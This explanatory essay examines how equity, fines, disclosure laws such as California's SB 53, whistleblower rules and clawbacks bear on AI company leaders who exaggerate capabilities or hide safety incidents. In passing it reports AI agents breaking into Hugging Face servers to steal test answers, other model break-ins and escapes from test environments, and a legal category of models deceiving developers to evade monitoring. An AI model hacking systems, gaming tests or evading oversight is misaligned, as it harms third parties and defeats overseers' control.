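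Removing one person's shares is therefore likely to help most with decisions that person makes alone. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release. When Altman makes that decision himself, delaying a release costs him almost nothing through OpenAI's share price. If he had held a 7 per cent stake, a delay that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would have cost him about $3 billion. It is impossible to know whether owning shares would have changed his decisions, and he might have been less candid than he has been without them.

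Altman now thinks refusing equity was a mistake. He called it a "big trust-destroying thing", because people assumed he must want something else. If OpenAI grants him a large stake around the time of its listing, researchers could compare his claims before and after, but they would have trouble isolating the effect of the shares because the listing would also change the company's legal duties.

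## What the law does about false statements by AI developers

US authorities have punished several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, but these were small businesses whose AI barely worked. California, New York and the European Union have also passed rules for the developers of the most capable models. The two states' fines are tiny compared with what those developers' leaders have at stake.

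### A shopping app run by hand

Nate was a private start-up that said its phone app could buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 the SEC (2025) sued its founder and chief executive, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He denies the criminal charges, and no court has yet tested the government's account.

In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that automation succeeded in 93 to 97 per cent of cases, and in more than 99 per cent on the sites that mattered most. According to the SEC, contract workers, many of them in the Philippines, were placing nearly every order by hand. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to him in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a $34 million funding round, and Saniger sold about $3 million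 of his shares to one of the investors.

The SEC alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete the purchases themselves, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they were to complete promptly. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that he restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and sometimes called the figures a trade secret. In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate's next funding round failed, and the company closed in January 2023. Investors lost nearly all of the more than $42 million they had put in.

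If the allegations are true, Saniger had both of the financial motives described earlier. He sold shares at an inflated price, and the company raised a far larger sum in cheap capital. The truth came out 28 months after his email to the investor, close to the 31.5-month average in the accounting cases. Each criminal charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, which ought to outweigh $3 million, but he may have expected the technology to start working before anyone checked.

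Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. In June the firm expected pretrial motions in September and a court conference on 5 November 2026.

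### Presto and the first penalties

Presto Automation sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants and went public in September 2022. It told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that the first version to use Presto's own technology needed workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, to enter every order. A better version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed them for about 70 per cent of orders. Presto had advertised success rates of 95 per cent or more "without intervention", but it counted only intervention by the restaurant's own staff.

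Several senior executives raised concerns internally. One complained in January 2023 that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". The following month, an executive, possibly the same one, exercised stock options before Presto had corrected its claims. Presto corrected the claims only after learning that the SEC was investigating.

The company settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, according to *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025). Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares five months earlier, so there may have been little money to collect. The order was against the company alone, so it imposed no direct penalty on the executives who knew the truth.

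The SEC's first penalties for exaggerated AI claims were also small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 for advertising AI abilities they did not have. Individuals can face prison. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-software company, fabricated results for an AI product and was sentenced to a year and a day. But a pardon can undo a criminal case, as it did in March 2025 for Trevor Milton, whose electric-lorry company Nikola had filmed a prototype rolling downhill as if it were driving.

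### Why these claims were provable

Nate and Presto made numerical claims about the present. Each company had internal messages that contradicted its numbers, and a judge needs no expertise in machine learning to understand that people in a call centre were doing the work. Many private suits fail because the statements at issue were puffery or forecasts, but that would not be much of a defence for a claim of "93% to 97%".

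Frontier developers' models do work, so their exaggerations are likely to be subtler. A company can choose to report its best test score or predict a breakthrough in two years, and no internal dashboard will show that either statement is false. A false account of a safety incident would be easier to prove, because the developer's logs record what the model did. If a company told investors that a model had never left its test environment and the logs showed that it had, the case would look much like Nate's, although the logs would be difficult to get.

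None of the AI cases in Quinn Emanuel's survey involved a frontier developer. The investors' suit over Tesla's self-driving claims came closest in subject, and it failed before the investors could demand internal documents.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It fills part of the gap left by securities law, because a developer can break it with a statement that no investor would care about. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they do.

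The attorney general does not have to show that anyone lost money or, as the text is written, that the company meant to deceive. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also covers only a narrow range of subjects. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, through a model helping with weapons, committing crimes autonomously or escaping control. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. Most claims about capabilities and timelines fall outside this definition, as does Musk's statement about the images Grok produced.

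Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The deadlines run from discovery, so a company that does not search its records has nothing to report. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies. A developer could therefore comply fully while the public and its shareholders learned almost nothing about an incident.

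The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no fine for them.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought most of the law into line with California's. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

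| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| False statements covered | Public statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's own framework | Much the same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to regulators' requests |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
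| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for these reports, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

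The EU's fines are much larger than the American ones, with a maximum of $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion of yearly turnover. But the fine for misleading information covers what a developer tells the regulator, so a boast to investors would not normally trigger it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before release, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

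### The hack below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's four break-ins probably did not meet the threshold either.

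The definition includes one kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer can easily dispute whether either condition is met.

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter reporting duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors,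 so OpenAI would no longer be the only company embarrassed by its disclosures.

### Complaints and investigations

In an early public accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December.

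The Hugging Face attack drew a stronger official response. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced another subpoena, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a wider inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

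These investigations mainly concern whether OpenAI controlled its models, rather than whether it lied about them. But investigators can subpoena the kind of internal records that the investors in the Tesla case never saw. If those records contradict OpenAI's public statements, a security investigation could also become a case about its disclosures.

California may also become better at checking technical claims. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). For now, SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

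### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That September the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might override such laws itself, which 24 attorneys general opposed in a joint letter, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may make states more hesitant to enforce them.

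SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. The safety commitments AI companies made with the White House in September 2026 are not binding, so they do not replace the state's penalties. California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November, when the Carnegie Endowment published a report on it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

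### A $1 million fine and a $15 billion stake

Suppose a founder owns 1.5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, a slightly larger share than each Anthropic founder has in Anthropic. Her stake is worth $15 billion. If publishing news of a safety incident would cut the company's value by 1 per cent, she would lose $150 million by publishing it. The largest penalty under SB 53 for a false statement about the incident is $1 million, or 1/150 of that loss.

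The real difference is far greater, because the company pays the fine. The founder bears only her 1.5 per cent share of it, or $15,000. The false statement protects $10,000 of her wealth for every dollar the fine costs her, at least until the truth comes out. If she sells her shares before then, she keeps the money and the remaining shareholders bear the whole fine.

Several false statements could bring several fines, but the state would have to prove 150 violations for the fines to total $150 million, and the founder would bear about $2 million of that. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion in the earlier example would cost her $22.5 million if this company had to pay it, which is a large sum but still much less than $150 million.

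The fine itself is therefore unlikely to deter her. The publicity might, because a lawsuit from the attorney general accusing a frontier developer of lying about catastrophic risk could easily cut the company's value by more than 1 per cent. That would hurt a founder who still held her shares, but not one who had already sold them. Securities law threatens individuals more, because the SEC and prosecutors can pursue them personally, as they did in Nate's case.

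### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, and bans contracts that prevent such reports. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and usually share the reports with directors every quarter.

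SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The protection may not cover an engineer who comes across an incident by chance, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation of SB 53.

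SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Duball describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact with two of the organisations reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to an evaluator even if it contained evidence of a catastrophic risk.

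SB 53 would probably prevent a company from using an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one to stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. It does not forbid agreements never to criticise the company in public, and it does not compensate employees whose shares fall in value after they report a problem. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only when securities law has been violated. SB 53 offers no reward, and even at the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, a reward from its largest fine would be only $300,000.

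In the EU, whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Would heavier penalties make companies say less?

Critics of SB 53's ban on false statements worry that companies will stop discussing catastrophic risk, because a chief executive who never mentions the risk in an interview cannot misdescribe it. Lawyers might also replace a frank account of the risk with warnings too general to prove wrong, as companies already do with forecasts.

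Companies are sometimes more accurate when they say less. SpaceX, for example, was more cautious about the outlook for AI profits in its prospectus than on its first earnings call. Silence about incidents does more harm, because outsiders often have no other source of information.

SB 53 probably does little to discourage developers from disclosing incidents. Its fines are small, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and large developers must publish some safety information anyway. In its first year, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that they apparently did not have to report under it. Public pressure may have prompted these disclosures, but the law clearly did not deter them.

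Much heavier liability, however, could discourage prompt disclosure. Anthropic published its first account of the break-ins six days after finding them and later withdrew part of its explanation. If an honest mistake could have cost it billions of dollars, its lawyers would have had good reason to delay the report until the investigation was complete. Any large increase in penalties should therefore keep the exception for good faith and protect companies that correct their mistakes promptly.

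The rule that companies must follow their own frameworks creates a harder problem, because the more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove that the company broke it. A developer can protect itself by writing a vague framework, or by weakening the old one and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, relied on an ambiguous sentence. Legislators can avoid this by specifying the facts that companies must report, instead of letting them choose their own promises. SB 53 does this for incidents, but its threshold is too high to cover the Hugging Face attack.

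## Clawbacks: taking pay back after a misstatement

A clawback is a rule or contract term that requires a leader to return pay already received. The money comes from the leader personally, unlike the fines described above, which the company pays. Clawbacks matter most when a false statement helped to release an award.

In the earlier example, a leader who sold no shares still gained $160 million from a false claim, because the temporary peak in the company's value released an award worth $200 million. If the company always took that award back once the truth came out, she would lose $40 million instead. If it could do so only after someone proved that she had lied, and the chance of that was 20 per cent, she would still gain $120 million on average. The company would have to recover the award at least four times in five to eliminate her expected gain. A clawback that depends on proving the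 leader's guilt is therefore unlikely to deter much. The US rules don't require that proof.

### The American rules

Congress passed the first federal clawback in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, as section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It applies when a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, even if the leader did not commit it. In 2009 the SEC used it against Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of taking part in the fraud. He agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million. Shareholders cannot sue under section 304, so its effect depends on whether the SEC enforces it.

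Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) does not require misconduct, and it covers more people over a longer period than section 304. Covington's *SEC Proposes Rules on Clawback Policies* (2015) suggests that Congress was responding to the limits of section 304. The SEC did not adopt the detailed version, Rule 10D-1, until October 2022. It requires stock exchanges to delist companies that do not have and follow a clawback policy. The exchanges' own rules took effect on 2 October 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*, and companies had until 1 December to adopt their policies. Section 304 still applies.

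| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement caused by misconduct | Any restatement that corrects a material error |
| People | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All executive officers, including former ones |
| Period | 12 months after the false accounts came out | The three full financial years before the company had to restate |
| Fault | Someone's misconduct | None |
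| Pay covered | Bonuses, incentive pay, all share pay, and profits from selling shares | Pay that depended at least partly on a financial measure |
| Sum | All of it | The excess over what correct accounts would have produced, before tax |
| Who collects | The SEC, for the company | The company |

The newer rule covers more people and more restatements than Section 304, but a smaller part of their pay. It excludes profits from selling shares and shares that vest simply because the leader stays in the job, both of which Section 304 covers.

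Rule 10D-1 also applies to errors that were too small to matter in the old accounts but would distort the current year's accounts if the company corrected them all at once. In 2022 Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, cited figures showing that corrections of this kind had grown to about three-quarters of all restatements. If the rule didn't cover them, a company could avoid most recoveries by calling its errors minor.

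The SEC accepted that some executives would lose pay over mistakes they had nothing to do with. Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the SEC's reasoning that the purpose is to recover money paid in error, no matter who made the error. Being honest does not entitle an executive to a bonus she never earned. The company may not compensate her for the loss, and she must return the full sum even if she has already paid tax on it.

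The independent directors may waive recovery only if collecting the money would cost more than the amount owed, break certain foreign laws or damage a staff pension plan. A company also cannot gain by delaying its decision to restate, because the three years count back from the date when it concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it had to restate, or from the date of a court's or regulator's order if that came earlier.

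### When the pay depended on the share price

A bonus tied to profit is easy to recalculate. If an executive received 1 per cent of profit and the company later corrects its reported profit from $500 million to $400 million, she owes $1 million. An award tied to the share price is much harder to recalculate, because nobody knows what the price would have been if investors had seen the right figures.

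The SEC included such awards anyway, because false accounts affect the share price and so lead to excess pay. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC approves executive officer incentive compensation clawback rules* reports that the SEC admitted the calculations might need expert knowledge and considerable judgement. The rule requires only a reasonable estimate, which the company must document and give to the exchange. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, objected that the rule should have covered only accounting measures. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues more broadly that the SEC requires recoveries Congress never authorised.

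Companies usually make the estimate with an event study, which compares how the share price moved on the day the error became public with how the wider market moved. When an award depends on a market-value milestone, a small difference in the estimate can decide whether the leader keeps the award. Suppose a leader earns 0.2 per cent of the company when its value averages $110 billion, and it averages $112 billion while the accounts overstate revenue. If an expert finds that the error added $1.5 billion to the company's value, she keeps the whole award. If the expert finds that it added $3 billion, the company would have missed the milestone and she owes more than $200 million. The two estimates differ by 1.3 per cent of the company's value, about as much as a volatile share moves on an ordinary day.

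The expert also has to separate the error's effect on the share price from the effect of the reaction to it. Part of the fall in price after a restatement reflects lost trust and expected lawsuits. Investors would have had no reason to lose trust if they had seen the correct revenue from the start. A leader's lawyers can therefore argue for a much smaller figure than the fall in price suggests, and they are usually arguing with a company she runs or used to run.

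Few companies have had to do this so far. *Proxy Season Post-Mortem* (2026), a set of course materials on pay disclosures, describes how the insurer Genworth hired an outside expert for an event study because its executives' pay had depended on shareholder returns. At Barnes & Noble Education, which runs college bookshops, executives appeared to have met a share-price target, but the board apparently suspended the vesting of those shares when it began investigating the accounts. It later decided that the company had not met the target. The company had nothing to recover because the executives had not yet received the shares, which they could still earn later. By contrast, two former executives of the flooring maker Mohawk had not repaid what they owed when the company reported to shareholders.

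Holding shares back for longer makes recovery easier in practice, but Rule 10D-1 has a gap. It treats an award as received in the year the company met the financial target, even if the leader gets the shares much later. Suppose a company passes a market-value milestone in 2027, and the leader then only has to stay until 2034 to own the shares. If the company has to restate its accounts in 2032, the rule covers only pay received from 2029 to 2031, so she can keep the award even though she doesn't own the shares yet and the company could simply cancel them. The accounting frauds described earlier came to light sooner than in this example on average, but boards that use very late vesting should still write a longer recovery period into the contract.

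### Changes proposed in 2026

The three-year period reached its full length only in October 2026, because the exchange rules do not apply to pay received before October 2023. The duty to recover pay has not changed since then, but the SEC wants companies to disclose less about pay in general. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would revise what companies disclose about clawbacks, but it does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules it would amend.

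Under an SEC proposal, most companies would report the pay of two executives instead of at least five, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). A company must now name any executive in this group who has owed it money under a clawback for 180 days or more. If the new rules still apply this requirement only to executives whose pay is reported, companies would name fewer people who owe them money. Researchers would also lose data, since the study that linked misreporting to vega relied on the pay of the top five. However, a new table would track each share award from grant to payout, which would make it easier to see what a company could still take back.

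If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, companies would have to follow them from their 2029 reports to shareholders, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The separate disclosure proposal mentioned in the first section would also let newly listed companies of any size, and other companies below a $2 billion size threshold, report less about pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* notes that the SEC is still asking whether that threshold and the five-year period are right.

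### Companies that adopted clawbacks by choice

Many companies had clawback policies long before the exchanges required them. Equilar, a firm that collects pay data, found them at about four-fifths of the hundred largest US companies by revenue in 2010, up from fewer than a fifth in 2006. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had adopted clawbacks with companies that had not.

*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2012) found that companies restated their accounts less often after adopting a clawback. Investors reacted more strongly to those companies' profit announcements, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Auditors seemed to agree, since they charged lower fees, finished sooner and reported fewer serious weaknesses in the companies' financial controls.

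deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, paired each adopter with a similar company that had no clawback and compared how the two changed. To take invented numbers, suppose 8 per cent of adopters restated their accounts in the years before adoption and 4 per cent in the years after, while the rate at the paired companies fell from 7 to 5 per cent. Restatements were becoming rarer everywhere, so this method credits the clawback with 2 percentage points of the fall instead of 4. The researchers found that adopters became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign of manipulation, and that analysts' forecasts for them moved closer together.

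Pairing removes trends that affect both companies, but the adopters chose to have clawbacks. A board that introduces a clawback may also replace the finance chief and tighten its controls in the same year, perhaps after a scare. The accounts could then improve even if the clawback had no effect. Neither study can fully separate the effect of a clawback from the effect of having the kind of board that wants one.

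A fall in restatements can also mean that companies have become less willing to admit errors. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, gave financial executives a hypothetical case in which an auditor wanted to correct old accounts. When a clawback applied and more of their pay was at stake, they were less willing to agree to the correction. They resisted less when the auditor was high-quality. The other signs of improvement, such as lower audit fees, are harder to explain this way, so the early studies probably found some real benefit.

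A later paper, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2015), suggests that the benefit is smaller. After adopting clawbacks, companies used fewer optimistic accounting estimates but did more to raise profit through business decisions, such as cutting research. This shift was stronger at companies with good growth prospects. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Profits and share prices did better at first, but the gain reversed after about three years.

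A company does not have to restate its accounts because it spent too little on research, so a clawback does not recover pay that executives earned by cutting research to raise profits. Cutting safety tests to launch a model earlier would not require a restatement either. If an AI company's leaders feared a clawback over their accounts, they could respond by spending less on safety, although no study has looked for this.

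The compulsory rule should eventually provide better evidence, because companies did not choose it. But most large companies already had a policy of some kind, and there have been few recoveries to study.

### Banks and pay at risk without a restatement

Britain's rules for bankers, which regulators tightened after the 2008 financial crisis, apply even without a restatement. Banks must delay a large part of senior staff's bonuses, usually at least 40 per cent, and must be able to cancel the delayed part. Since 2015 they have also had to be able to take back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them, and for up to ten years when a senior manager is under investigation. A bank can cancel or take back a bonus if there is reasonable evidence that the employee misbehaved or made a serious error, or if the bank or the employee's unit suffers a serious failure of risk management.

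Barclays withheld pay from its former chief executive, Jes Staley, over a false statement unrelated to its accounts. In October 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that Staley had recklessly approved a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays then cancelled £17.8 million of bonuses and share awards that he had not yet received, and it did not have to estimate how much the letter had affected its share price.

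The British government wanted London to compete better for bankers, and in October 2025 the regulators cut the delay in paying the most senior managers to four years, about half the previous maximum. The shorter delay leaves a bank with less unpaid money to cancel when a problem surfaces late.

The best-known recovery of pay from a US bank's leaders was at Wells Fargo, where staff trying to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The fees from those accounts were tiny compared with the bank's revenue, so it did not restate its results. Its board still cancelled or took back about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay and about $67 million of the pay of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. Stumpf had already received about $28 million of the $69 million. Nearly all the rest of the pay the two lost was unvested shares and unexercised options.

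The false accounts also made a public statistic misleading. Wells Fargo regularly told investors how many products its average customer household held, and investors used the figure to judge how well the bank's strategy was working. In 2020 the bank paid $500 million to settle the SEC's case that it had misled investors about this. The figure was not part of the bank's audited financial statements, much as a benchmark score is not part of an AI company's, so Rule 10D-1 would not have required Stumpf to return anything even if it had existed then.

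Although the sums were large, the board acted late. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure and its consequences in 2013, but the directors did not cancel any pay until September 2016, after regulators had announced fines and senators had questioned Stumpf on television.

### Three events at an AI company

To see what the American rules would recover from an AI leader, suppose the chief executive of a listed developer has two equity awards. One released shares when the company's market value passed a milestone, and the other vests every quarter as long as she stays. Later, the company's accounts, a claim about a model, or a report on the model's safety turns out to be false.

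| Event | Does the company restate? | Market-value award | Time-vested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overstated revenue by a material amount | Yes | She returns it if the company would otherwise have missed the milestone | She returns a year's worth if misconduct caused the error and the SEC acts |
| It falsely claimed that a model could do skilled work unaided | Normally no | She keeps it | She keeps them |
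| It hid a safety incident | Only if the accounts left out a resulting cost or liability | She normally keeps it | She normally keeps them |

Suppose the company overstated its revenue by counting computing credits it had given to customers as sales. Rule 10D-1 applies to her market-value award because the award depends on the share price, and she may have to return it even if she knew nothing about the error. The rule doesn't cover her time-vested shares, even if she sold them at an inflated price. But if the error resulted from misconduct, the SEC can use section 304 to recover the shares that vested in the 12 months after the false accounts were published, along with her profits from any sales in those months.

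**A false capability claim.** The company's revenue was real, so its accounts were right despite the false claim. If the claim raised the company's value by $20 billion and carried it past the milestone, she keeps the award. The company could have to restate its accounts if the claim had affected them directly, for instance if it had recorded revenue from a contract that required the model to pass a test and had hidden that the model failed. Refunds to disappointed customers or a later fall in sales would reduce future profits without making the old accounts wrong.

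**A concealed safety incident.** US accounting rules require a company to record a probable loss that it can reasonably estimate. If a model had damaged a customer's systems and the company knew it would probably owe $3 billion, leaving out that loss could make the accounts false and trigger a clawback. If the model had escaped its test environment but harmed nobody, the company would have no loss to record. Most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 seem to have been of the second kind.

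A market-value award therefore pays for anything that raises investors' opinion of the company, but the company has to take it back only if its accounts were wrong. Awards with product goals have the same gap. If a company miscounted its robotaxis but its accounts were right, Rule 10D-1 would not require the leader to return shares she had earned from the count.

Rule 10D-1 does not apply to private companies such as OpenAI, and a newly listed company does not have to recover pay that its leaders received before the listing.

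### A clawback for false safety statements

Boards could close much of this gap by contract. The two main firms that advise shareholders on votes have pressed for stronger clawback policies, and *Proxy Season Post-Mortem* reports that some companies' policies now cover time-vested shares or misconduct unrelated to a restatement. A board could also make false safety statements grounds for a clawback when it grants a new award. Changing an old award would normally need the leader's consent.

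The contract would first have to specify which statements count. Published safety frameworks, test results for released models, incident reports and the prospectus are more suitable than interviews and forecasts, which should be left out, because the documents have fixed wording and are mostly about facts. If the list is narrow, leaders might move their exaggerations into speeches and predicted dates, much like the shift researchers found after accounting clawbacks. But a contract that covered everything a chief executive says would lead to frequent disputes.

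Finding a trigger would be harder. An auditor can refuse to approve false accounts until the company corrects them, but no equivalent procedure exists for a safety report. If the trigger were the company's own correction, leaders would lose money by being honest. Under such a contract, Anthropic might never have published its second account of its break-ins, in which it admitted that the first had been too favorable to its models. A better trigger would be an outside finding that a statement was materially false when the company made it, with an exception for errors that the company corrected quickly and on its own initiative. The contract could borrow the SEC's wording and count back from the day when the company should have known about the error, so that nobody gained by ignoring it.

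Whether a clawback should require fault depends on the kind of pay. If a false safety report helped the company reach a milestone, the leader did not earn the award, even if she believed the report. Taking it back without proof of fault is no harsher than Rule 10D-1, and judging by the calculation at the start of this section, a weaker rule would probably not deter much. Time-vested shares are different because she did the work they paid for, so it seems fairer to require misconduct, as section 304 does.

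The contract would also need a simpler way to calculate the sum than an event study. News of a hidden incident usually comes out with other news, such as a new investigation or a paused product, and no expert could reliably separate their effects on the share price. The contract could instead set a fixed amount. For example, it could cancel any milestone the company reached between the false statement and its correction, and let the company try to reach it again, as Barnes & Noble Education did.

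None of this would affect the shares a founder has held from the beginning, because they are not pay. For Musk and the Anthropic founders, those shares are worth far more than what their companies have recently paid them. A clawback could sensibly cover only the profit from selling such shares at an inflated price. In the earlier example, the leader who sold everything at the peak gained $60 million after the expected penalty. If she always had to return the $100 million that the false claim added to her sale proceeds, she would lose $40 million. A founder would have to agree to such a term, or Congress would have to extend section 304 beyond accounting.

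### Who would decide

Directors see the evidence first, but they have a poor record of acting on problems that are not yet public. *Excessive Risk-taking and the Structure of Executive Compensation* (Athanasakou, Goh and Ferreira, 2011) studied how boards adjusted chief executives' option grants from 1994 to 2008. Boards granted fewer options after signs of excessive risk, such as unusually high research spending. They did not cut grants after signs of aggressive accounting, and they reacted less to excessive risk where the accounting was most aggressive. The paper suggests that flattering accounts either hid the problem from directors or made directors more tolerant of risk. It also cites earlier work by Cheng and Farber, who found that boards cut option grants after a restatement, once the problem was public.

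These findings are about new grants rather than recoveries, but Wells Fargo and Barclays fit the pattern. In both cases, the largest decisions followed a public finding by a regulator. Directors of an AI company would also have to judge whether a statement about a model was false, and they would probably get most of their information from the executives whose pay was at stake.

It would be more reliable for someone outside the company to decide whether the statement was false and material, and for the independent directors to then collect a sum fixed by the contract. The directors could waive it only on narrow grounds like those in Rule 10D-1. A state attorney general could make the finding in a case about catastrophic risk, but those cases will be rare and slow. For most statements, a technical evaluator with access to the company's logs would have to make the finding.

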